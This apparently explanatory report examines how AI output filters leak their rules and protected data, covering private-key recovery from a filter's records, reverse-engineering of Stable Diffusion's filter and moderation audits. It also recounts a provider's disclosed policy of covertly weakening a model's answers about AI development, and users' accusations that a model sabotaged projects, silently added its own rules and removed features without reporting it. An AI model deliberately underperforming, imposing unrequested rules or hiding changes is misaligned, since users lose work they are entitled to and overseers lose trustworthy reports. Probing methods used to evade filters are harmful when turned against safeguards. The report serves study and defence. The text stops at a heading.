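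Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the students having had a very bad teacher. They doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss. Their student model had only half a billion parameters, so the exact balance may differ for commercial models. However, the developers most able to copy a leading model can probably also afford further training.

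These defences also differ from decoys in which users they harm. A decoy reaches an innocent user only when the filter makes a mistake, whereas a provider that spoils every trace gives worse explanations to all its customers. Restricting the measure to suspected copiers would spare most customers, but copiers and customers can ask for the same thing. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would harm both a researcher who needs the proof and a rival who wants to train on it.

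## Experiments on what filters reveal about their rules and protected data

A filter that stops a model from repeating private text needs some record of that text, and it reacts when an answer matches the record. Anyone who can see the reaction can learn something about the record. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) looked for such leaks in several parts of AI services. They took the term "side channel" from cryptography, where attackers have broken sound ciphers by watching incidental signs such as error messages or power use. In an AI service, the sign may be that an expected answer does not appear.

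### Why blocking a text confirms it

Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose personal information. One remedy is a filter that compares every answer with the training data and blocks exact matches. If this filter works perfectly, the model never outputs a passage from its training data, so anyone who gets it to output a passage can be certain that the passage was not in that data. This is a form of membership inference, working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data.

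Confirming with certainty that a passage was in the training data is harder. If the model doesn't write the passage, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have produced other words anyway. If a prober can switch the filter off, and the model writes the passage only when it is off, then the filter blocked the passage and the passage was in the training data. If the filter can't be switched off, the prober needs a situation in which the model would almost certainly write the passage without the filter. The passage's absence then suggests that the filter blocked it.

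What a filter reveals when it fires depends on what it compares answers with. A filter that looks for insults or weapon designs reveals something about its rule but nothing about the training data. A filter against verbatim copying checks answers against the training data, so each time it fires, it reveals something about what that data contains.

### Copilot's training cutoff

GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to work out when GitHub had last collected the model's training data. They took a random sample of changes to tqdm, a popular open-source library with a dated public history, and checked whether Copilot would write the new code from each change with the filter on. The share it would write rose noticeably for changes made in October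 2021, and it would write the code from every sampled change after that. They concluded that GitHub had probably stopped collecting data that month, which matched the cutoff of other models of the time from OpenAI, the developer of Copilot's model.

Individual results were less reliable, and the answer was clear only from the pattern across many dates. Copilot also wrote some code from before October 2021. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the filter used approximate matching, but GitHub had not published how it worked.

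A training cutoff is not very sensitive, and the code was already public. Applying the same reasoning to a model trained on hospital records could do more harm, because a blocked sentence might confirm that a particular patient's file was in the training data.

The measurement applies to Copilot as it was in 2023. A provider can avoid this leak for public material by comparing answers with a public collection instead of the training data, as the code filter on Microsoft's Azure does. A match then shows only that the code is public. No such collection exists for private records.

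### Stopping or rewriting

Copilot's filter withheld a suggestion if about 150 characters of it overlapped with the training data, according to *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). A service with such a filter can have the model try again until an answer passes. But if the model gives a memorised passage a very high probability, every attempt may produce the same words, and the user gets no answer.

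Ippolito and colleagues designed an alternative, MemFree decoding, which changes the answer as the model writes it. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a sequence of ten tokens from the training data. If it would, MemFree rules it out and the model chooses another. The check has to be fast, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a sequence it has stored but occasionally flags one it has not. For a training collection of about 800 gigabytes, a 1.6-gigabyte filter was enough to cover the sequences that recurred often, which models are most likely to memorise.

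The researchers tested MemFree on models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and had it generate the next 50. When a model would otherwise have reproduced the passage closely, MemFree made the continuation much less similar to the original. It had little effect on continuations that were already different.

But near-copies still got through. If a filter blocks runs of ten copied tokens, changing one token in every ten is enough to evade it, so a 50-token passage may need only five changes and keep 90% of its text. Some of the failures Ippolito and colleagues examined were of this kind. They also found that Copilot's output sometimes passed its own filter because of small errors, such as "AS" instead of "as" in a standard software licence. Even for models with no filter, the number of passages that appeared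 to be memorised was up to twice as high when near-copies were counted along with exact ones.

A rewritten answer has no gap, so a user who doesn't know the original may never notice the change. A prober who knows which word to expect is more likely to detect it, especially if the model rarely chooses any other word. Suppose a different word always appears when the filter fires. If the model would normally choose the expected word 99% of the time, a different word appears only 1% of the time without the filter, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the filter fired by 100. If the model would choose the expected word only 20% of the time, a different word appears 80% of the time anyway, and seeing one multiplies the odds by just 1.25.

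A filter's rewriting is hard to detect in loose prose, where many words would fit, but easy to detect in a licence, a poem or a program, where only one continuation is right. Rewriting can even reveal more than stopping the output does, because the position of the wrong word shows where the match was completed.

### Private keys in a filter's records

Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much a rewriting filter could reveal. They added a MemFree-style filter to GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The filter blocked every 20-token sequence from the models' training data. They then added 1,000 private keys to the filter's records to simulate a model trained on files containing such keys. A private key is a long random string that a computer uses to prove its identity to another, so anyone who has it can impersonate its owner. The models had never been trained on the keys, so anything the researchers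 recovered had to come from the filter.

They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of around 340,000 queries per key. The success rate was 90.3% for the smallest model and 89.8% for a model over 20 times larger. A leak from a model's memory would normally grow with the model's size, since larger models memorise more.

A 512-byte key is too long to guess in one attempt, but the filter let the researchers confirm it in small pieces. Similarly, a thief may need 10,000 attempts to open a four-digit combination lock that only opens or stays shut, but at most 40 if it clicks at each correct digit. The researchers could judge whether a token was the right next piece with more than 99.9% accuracy. With over 10,000 candidates at each step, that error rate could still leave about ten wrong tokens that looked right, but later steps tended to rule these out.

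In this case, rewriting moved the signal rather than hiding it. The filter always supplied another token instead of refusing or returning nothing, so the researchers got their information from the substitution.

Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped either, because the guarantee doesn't extend to a filter that keeps an exact record of the same data. Adding or removing a single item can change whether the filter reacts, which is what differential privacy is meant to prevent.

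The experiment favoured the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the filter worked and knew a short stretch of the document next to the secret, and that the provider had no specific defence against side channels. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the recovery of one key to about 340 days, although a better method might need far fewer queries, since a key holds only a few thousand bits. A filter that reacted only to longer matches would require the attacker to know more of the document in advance, but it would let longer copied passages through.

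This 2023 test on small models measured what a filter could leak under those conditions, not what any current service leaks. But the leak came from the filter's rule rather than a weakness in GPT-Neo, so a more capable model would not remove it. It is safer to find keys and similar secrets in the training data and delete them before training, because the filter then has no record of them to reveal.

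### Filters that pool users' requests

A cap on queries works less well against someone who spreads them over many accounts. A provider can look for such people by comparing each new request with recent requests from all its users. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a published defence of this type for image classifiers. It stores a fingerprint of every image and rejects any new one that closely resembles an earlier one, because attackers who want to fool a classifier often submit the same picture many times with tiny changes.

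The defence makes one user's result depend on what other users have sent. If a person uploads a picture for the first time and the service rejects it, someone else has probably uploaded it before. To measure this leak, the researchers submitted 1,000 images on behalf of simulated users and held back another 1,000. They then uploaded all 2,000 and used the rejections to guess, correctly in every case, which ones the users had sent.

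The method can only confirm a suspicion, because the prober needs a copy of the picture or something very close to it. It could still do harm if, for example, a person who had obtained a confidential scan used the method to find out whether a clinic had submitted that scan to a diagnostic service. A perfect score is easier to achieve with small, varied test images than in a service where many users send nearly identical material.

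Text services can have a similar problem. A provider can help people recognise AI-written text by storing everything its model writes and letting them check passages against the store. The designers of one such system acknowledged that this also lets people check whether the model wrote a passage for another user.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a pooled filter could wait for a random number of similar requests before it reacts. This would make the signal less clear, but a rejection on the prober's first attempt would still suggest that someone else had sent a similar request. Keeping each user's history separate removes the leak between users, but also removes the protection against attackers who use multiple accounts. OpenAI's monitoring of suspicious cybersecurity activity is closer to this second approach because it adds up each customer's own traffic, so a leak could occur only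 between people who share a customer account.

Comparing different people's data before training can also cause leaks. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. In another experiment, the researchers planted a mislabelled copy of a target image in the training data. With a form of deduplication that deletes every copy of a repeated item, the planted copy was removed only if the target was also there. The finished model's behaviour showed whether it had learned from the planted copy, and therefore whether the target had been in the data. The attack identified 98% of the targets that were present and wrongly identified 0.01% of those that were not. Without deduplication, an earlier attack that also planted one copy identified 4% at the same error rate.

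For this attack, the attacker must be able to add material to the training data, which is possible when a developer collects that data from the open web. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider the privacy risks of leaving duplicates far worse.

### Removing data from the model

A provider would not need a filter to suppress information that it could remove from the model itself. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, showed that a crude attempt can draw attention to the data it was meant to remove. They called this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

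In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to make it forget 100 photographs of one of them. The table compares the model's errors under several methods of forgetting with those of a model trained without the photographs.

| Model | Errors on the 100 photographs | Errors on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 10.2% |
| Trained again without the 100 photographs | 15.3% | 10.3% |
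| Celebrity removed from the possible answers | 100% | 18.2% |
| Further training with random names for the 100 photographs | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Carefully chosen noise added to the weights | 8.0% | 14.5% |

A model that was not trained on these photographs of a celebrity still recognises the person in most of them, because it has learned the face from other photographs. Removing the celebrity from the possible answers, much as an output filter does, makes every answer wrong. This zero score is as far from the first model's accuracy as the original model's perfect score is, and it shows an observer that someone has tampered with the answers.

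The model's confidence can also reveal the removal. After training with random names, the model was about as unsure of the forgotten images as if it were guessing blindly. It was more confident about other images, including ones it had never seen. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities could therefore pick out the images that someone had tried to erase. Adding noise to the weights made the confidence levels look more natural but caused more mistakes on everyone else's photographs.

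The same problem arises when a filter protects a list of names. Suppose a chatbot normally says it has no information about an unfamiliar person, but gives a different stock sentence for anyone on the list. That stock sentence then reveals who is on the list. To avoid this, the filter would have to imitate the answer the model would have given if it had never had the data. A blank or a refusal is safe only if the service also gives it for many names not on the list.

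### Stable Diffusion's hidden list

Providers also try to keep the rules themselves secret. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, came with a filter whose code anyone could read. The code turned each finished picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared it with 17 stored vectors. If the picture was too similar to any of them, the filter replaced it with a black image. Three more vectors, for especially sensitive subjects, made the filter stricter whenever a picture came close to one of them. The developers published all the vectors but not the words they had made them from.

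In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the 17 hidden concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. They compare the vectors to scrambled passwords, which are hard to reverse but easy to check guesses against. Guessing was practical because there are only so many words a developer would plausibly want to block. After publishing their results, they learned that an online repository not mentioned in the filter's documentation contained a plain version of the list, which confirmed that their method had worked.

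All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not check for violence or gore, even in pictures of children, although the three especially sensitive subjects were all depictions of children. A company that built an app on Stable Diffusion might reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" covered such images and so seen no reason to add its own.

Rando and colleagues used this case to argue against secrecy. They cited an old principle of computer security, that a system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works. Documentation lets outside experts find and fix weaknesses, and lets developers adapt a filter to their own users. A hidden list could also conceal censorship of subjects that have nothing to do with safety. The developers replied that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted this as a valid reason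 but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it.

A stronger reason for secrecy would be that people who know a rule can more easily get around it. Here, secrecy gave little such protection, because the researchers could get explicit pictures past the filter without knowing what was on the list. The evidence is weaker for services that keep the whole filter on their own computers. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion's filter and test guesses against it privately and without limit, whereas a chatbot's operator can count requests and suspend accounts. Still, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they closely approximated the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from the responses alone.

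Access to the filter also helped Rando and colleagues find false positives. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The filter's vectors evidently encoded an association that its developers did not intend.

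### Audits of moderation services

Larger studies have used the same signals to look for systematic bias. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. Websites use these services to screen users' posts, and OpenAI's also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. The researchers could not see inside the services, but each returned scores showing how strongly it had reacted.

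The table gives error rates from 2024 on two collections of text, one of fairly long comments and one of short posts. Half of the comments were toxic and half were harmless.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Harmless short posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
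| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% |
| Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% |

Part of the difference comes from the score at which each service flags text. Google's service missed very little because it flagged so much, and a website could choose a stricter or looser threshold. But a threshold cannot explain why a service treats some groups differently from others. In a third collection of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

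To find the cause, Hartmann and colleagues took a sentence, changed only the word for a group of people, and compared the scores. In a neutral sentence, changing "straight" to "gay", for example, should make no difference. In about 35,000 such comparisons, sentences about most minority groups received higher hate scores than the same sentences about the corresponding majority. The effect was largest for the word "gay", which raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found little bias of this kind for Latino and Asian people.

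They also measured how much each word in a misclassified sentence contributed to its score, then read a sample of about 900 false positives. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 27% of the sample for Microsoft's service and 20% for Amazon's, but only 6% for Perspective. Other common false positives were arguments against hate speech and slurs used by members of a group among themselves. All five services also often missed hateful statements that avoided obvious words. The services had apparently learned to treat the name of a group as evidence of hatred, probably because such names appear often in the hateful examples used to train them.

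The researchers worked much like a prober, sending many similar requests, changing one thing at a time and watching for a reaction. Some tests ran continuously for two weeks because two services accepted only about one query a second. The caps and temporary blocks that providers use against probing would have made the audit slower or impossible. If the services had silently altered texts instead of returning scores, the researchers would first have had to work out which texts had been altered, and would have missed many false positives.

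The results can also help people who want to post hate speech, since they show which kinds each service tends to miss. Hartmann and colleagues still recommend that providers say more about their services' limitations and give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. If a website knows that a service often flags harmless posts about gay people, it can send flagged posts on that subject to a human moderator instead of deleting them.

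Audits of newer filters built on language models have found similar errors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that companies can use to screen a chatbot's requests and answers. They used sentences from the web, each already flagged by at least one older filter. Llama Guard, from Meta, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned people who were not transgender. The other two filters also flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often. Two linguistics students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the material that the three filters flagged. This figure is rough, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and other readers might have been stricter.

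In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined whether customers can correct such errors once they know about them. They used an existing collection of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. One filter, WildGuard, flagged every friendly use, although its developers had designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

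ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, is one of the systems that take their rules as written instructions, which a customer can read and change. When Chance and Chang instructed it that friendly uses were acceptable, its score for recognising them rose from 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. However, it had become more lenient towards both friendly and abusive uses rather than better at telling them apart, so it was more likely to miss real abuse. WildGuard and Llama Guard offered no way to make even this adjustment in the study, and the reasons for their decisions were also the hardest to see.

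## One confirmed case: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers either built a filter themselves or tested one that was publicly known. Evidence about hidden filters in commercial services is scarcer, because usually only the provider can confirm that they exist. Anthropic confirmed one on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. In the model's system card, a long document about its abilities and safety tests, the company disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. The next day, it announced that it was ending this policy.

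### Announced and hidden safeguards

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, largely because of its skill at hacking. To release the model to everyone, the company added filters. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable would hand certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the launch announcement in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on his blog, Interconnects. Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback, and its early data showed none in more than 95% of sessions.

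The safeguard for AI development worked differently. It covered requests aimed at building the most advanced language models, and Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In the original passage, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

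Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal signals as it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a provider can store the altered behaviour separately and apply it only to flagged requests. Anthropic did not specify when it would use each method or what a weakened answer would look like.

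With any of these methods, Fable still wrote the answer, so a log that named it as the author would have been accurate. Users who discovered OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex could see the substitute model's name in their logs, but Fable users had no such record to check.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and would not affect the vast majority of coding work. It cited safety as its reason, worrying that Claude would speed up other developers' work on powerful systems that might lack adequate safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected some rivals to ignore them.

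### How the practice became known

By most accounts, people learned of the hidden limits from the system card. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) traced the criticism, which began within hours of the release, to a paragraph in the 319-page document. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* located the passage on page 13, and Willison credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting it.

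Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported instead that researchers had noticed Fable quietly sending some requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not mention this. The original passage contradicts both claims, because it disclosed the limits and ruled out a change of model. Engadget described no test and gave no example of an altered answer. It may have confused the hidden limits with the announced fallbacks.

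Anthropic put the limits into effect, and a revised version of its *System Card* (2026) refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched". But nobody has shown that a particular user received a weakened answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on social media insisted the true rate must have been far above 0.03%. They had already heard about the policy, though, and people who expect sabotage can easily mistake an ordinary error for it.

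The lack of a documented detection also does not prove that the limits were undetectable, because users had little time to detect them. If the filter had altered 0.03% of requests at random, someone who sent 200 requests on each of two days would have had an 11% chance of receiving at least one altered answer. For most users the chance was even lower, because Anthropic expected the alterations to affect a few organisations.

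An affected organisation had a better chance of detecting altered answers. Suppose the filter altered the answers to 30% of the organisation's requests, and those weakened answers passed a check 70% of the time instead of 90%. The overall pass rate would fall to 84%, and detecting that drop would take about 260 checked answers, with the same error limits as in the earlier examples. A program could run that many simple checks in two days. But the limits applied from Fable's first day, so the organisation had no record of unaltered answers to establish the 90% baseline. Advice on training a large model is also much harder to check than a short piece of code.

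The organisation could instead have given Opus 4.8 the same tasks. If Fable had done better on most programming but worse on training infrastructure, the reversal would have been suspicious. The research on swapped models lacks matched comparisons of this kind, and no one published one for Fable during those two days. The filter was exposed by the provider's own disclosure, so it is unclear whether users would have found it by themselves.

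### The objections

Lambert found the announced filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. He objected to a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me", which he called misaligned by definition. He also argued that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He thought a company willing to weaken its model without telling users might next have the model silently interfere with a workplace whose use of AI the company considered unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done so.

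Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the limits would increase its advantage over others without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that restrictions on AI research would also hold back work on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

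Some critics worried that academics would no longer be able to test the model properly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos, 84.3% for Fable and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic could explain why Fable scored lower than Mythos because it knew that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a filter and continued with Opus. An outside tester can count announced fallbacks too. With a silent limit, the tester would see only a lower score and might conclude that the model was worse at the task.

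The policy could also have made it harder to spot misbehaviour by the model. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If another developer found that Fable was giving it subtly bad advice, it would have to work out whether the cause was Anthropic's policy or the model's misalignment. Mowshowitz noted the tension between wanting a model that never sabotages its users and adding a safeguard that makes it less helpful to some of them.

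Mowshowitz nevertheless defended part of Anthropic's position. He thought the company had good reason to keep rivals from using Fable to build competing models, and that users who disliked the restrictions could still use Opus. He also argued that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. That comparison is limited because a reader can usually tell that a story is tame, while a programmer may not notice that model-training code is slightly worse than it could have been.

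### Anthropic's reasons for hiding the limits

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, apologised, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced by Willison, it explained that visible safeguards must be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, which had allowed it to release Fable quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

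The first step in this argument is sound. A visible fallback clearly shows anyone who sends a request whether the filter fired, which Mowshowitz compared to handing out an oracle. If the fallback is hidden, the prober has to guess from the quality of the answers. Hiding it probably works better for large-scale AI training than for most subjects, because each guess could require an expensive experiment.

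It also makes sense that making a visible filter more robust would lead to more false positives. Suppose a filter scores requests and fires when the score exceeds a threshold. People who see it fire can reword their requests until they score just below the threshold. The provider can respond by lowering the threshold, but then the filter also catches innocent requests with similar scores, such as a student's questions about how language models work. Better classifiers could separate the two groups, but they take time to develop. If nobody can tell when the filter fires, fewer people will know to reword their requests, and the provider can keep the higher threshold.

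Anthropic did not establish how large the difference is, because it gave no false-positive rate for either version. Mowshowitz suggested, for comparison, that a visible filter might fire ten times as often as the hidden one, on 0.3% of requests. Suppose the hidden filter fires on 30 of every 100,000 requests, of which 27 are real attempts to build a frontier model and three are mistakes. If the visible filter catches the same 27 but fires 300 times, it makes 273 mistakes, or 91 times as many.

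Each mistake by the hidden filter does more harm than one by the visible filter, however, because the user may build on the bad answer instead of looking elsewhere. In this example, the hidden filter's mistakes still do less total harm unless each one is more than 91 times as harmful as a visible one. That seems unlikely for a quick programming question, but it is possible if the advice shapes a long and expensive training run.

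This calculation leaves out everyone whose answers the filter never altered. Mowshowitz argued that suspicion could do more harm than the alterations, and imagined users worrying about 3% of their requests. If the filter altered 0.03%, at least 99 out of every 100 worries would be false alarms. Each could lead someone to repeat work, pay for a second model or discard a good answer. A visible safeguard avoids most of this harm because users who see no notice can infer that no fallback occurred, if they trust the company to send one every time.

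Hidden filters also make false positives harder to correct. When it announced the visible version, Anthropic gave users three ways to report a mistaken fallback: a feedback command in its programming tool Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps, and an appeal form for API customers. Users cannot report a mistake they do not know about, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its own tests and monitoring to find out whether a hidden filter was as accurate as it hoped.

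The argument about time is weaker. Lambert had asked on launch day why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. The company switched to that approach within days by accepting more false positives. It had made a similar choice for its other filters, putting robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. Anthropic could therefore have launched with a broad visible filter, though it lacked the time to build one that was also precise.

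Publishing the policy also removed some of the benefit of applying it covertly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans have little effect. Any rival that read the system card would have known which of Fable's answers to distrust. That knowledge could have deterred a rival from using Fable for the affected work, much as known decoys might deter an attacker, but it also deterred Lambert. Keeping the policy secret would have avoided that problem only until someone discovered it, and would probably have harmed the company's reputation more.

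### False positives in the visible filters

Anthropic's other filters, which were visible to users, misfired at launch. On 10 June, the question "What is protein?" made Fable fall back to Opus, according to Understanding AI, though Fable soon answered it normally. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic later acknowledged that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

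These complaints do not prove that visibility caused the problem. The biology and cybersecurity filters guard against weapons and serious attacks, so Anthropic had reason to make them broad even if nobody could see when they were triggered. The fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions are also not directly comparable to the hidden limits on 0.03% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests and the two figures concern different subjects.

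False positives also fell later, while the filters stayed visible. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results should be among those that benefit most. So even if a visible filter has to be broader at first, a provider can considerably reduce the number of harmless requests it catches within two months. However, the 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks and does not measure how many harmful requests the updated filter missed.

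### The replacement

On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the system card's passage about hidden limits and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. The original wording is now found mainly in other people's quotations. The new safeguard covers the same kinds of AI development, and its effect when triggered depends on how the customer is using the model.

| Where the request is made | What happens | What a prober learns |
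|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | The latest Opus model answers, and a notice names it | That the filter fired |
| API, by default | The service blocks the request and returns a reason with a category | That the filter fired, and for which subject |
| API, with automatic fallback switched on | A designated model answers, and the response records the switch | That the filter fired, with a substitute answer |
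| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the system records an event | That the filter fired, from the session's events |

The default API response is the most useful to a prober because a program can read and count the categories. If the categories distinguish the four subjects of Fable's new filters, each request has five possible outcomes, counting a normal answer, and can reveal up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a plain yes or no. In practice, a prober who already knows the subject learns little from its label and more from whether the filter triggers on requests near its boundary. The apps also show whether it triggers, but testing many requests in them is slower.

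With automatic fallback, the prober also gets an answer from a known model, Opus, but learns little about the filter's rule from it, since anyone can ask Opus the same question directly. None of these responses includes a score showing how close the request came to the threshold or marks the words that triggered the filter. A prober has to work these out by comparing many requests, and Anthropic can watch for accounts that do this.

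An honest developer can use the same information to keep a product working. A program that receives a refusal can retry with another model, warn its users or exclude the affected results from a benchmark. Under the original policy, the program would have treated the weakened answer as the best Fable could give.

### Concerns about the model

The revised card also briefly describes how the hidden limits affected the model itself. Anthropic assesses its models for signs of wellbeing or distress, to the extent that they are capable of either. Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The company compared this to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had seen in an earlier model that kept switching between answers.

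Anthropic then monitored the model's visible behaviour and internal signals. It reports that the launched version showed no more apparent distress than the model without the limits. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the original effect was or how sensitive the measurements were. The prototypes suggest that weakening a model without leaving obvious traces takes some care. A user who saw Fable repeatedly fail to settle on an answer might have suspected a problem without knowing its cause.

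Anthropic also gave its models internal documents about the limits and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch but does not list them. Mythos 5 preferred the replacement, which hands requests to another model instead of altering the original model's abilities, but still expressed some concerns. These answers are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked for them to be checked against evidence from inside the model.

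### The September model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, no longer has a separate section on new safeguards, but the system still included the filter for AI development. When the company tested Fable 5.1 with its filters on, Opus 5, rather than Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests about AI research. An AI researcher whose request triggered the filter by mistake would therefore get an answer from a newer model than in June.

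The tests also showed that the substitute models used in a fallback behaved slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on several measures of alignment, including overall misaligned behaviour. Anthropic noted that these models were also less able to help someone do harm.

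## Disputed cases: what users inferred from bad answers

Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 lasted about two days in June 2026, but they made many AI researchers quicker to suspect the company. In the last week of November, about two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects.

### The November accusations

The dispute began on 24 November with a post on X by Pietro Schirano, a developer whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work for Anthropic. He wrote that Claude models used for AI research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post had nearly three million views within four days, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage, which passed Claude's work to a model from OpenAI or Google instead.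 He said Claude would admit to a mistake when challenged but would not explain the mistake.

Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared the results of two image models trained on his own artwork. Claude had helped build one, which trained for 24,000 steps, and Google's Gemini Neon had helped build the other, which trained for only 4,000. (Each step adjusts the model's weights once.) He then had Gemini audit his other projects. He said the audit found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and that one model ran 1.6 times faster after he removed Claude's changes.

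Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating company Keeper, as writing that Claude "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in the software that predicts attraction. He also accused it of deliberately spoiling a model that estimates users' IQ. As evidence, he published time-stamped extracts from the company's records in which Claude appears to agree to add the racial preferences, then removes them without reporting it.

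凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report on the dispute in Chinese. According to this summary, the extracts came from Keeper's Claude logs and Slack messages, and showed Claude interfering with an engineer's work on matching by race and skin colour. Kozloski said they proved that Claude had made up its own moral rules and laundered them through its subagents, the helper models it gives parts of a job to. Some readers found the product more disturbing than Claude's interference with it.

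### Anthropic's explanation

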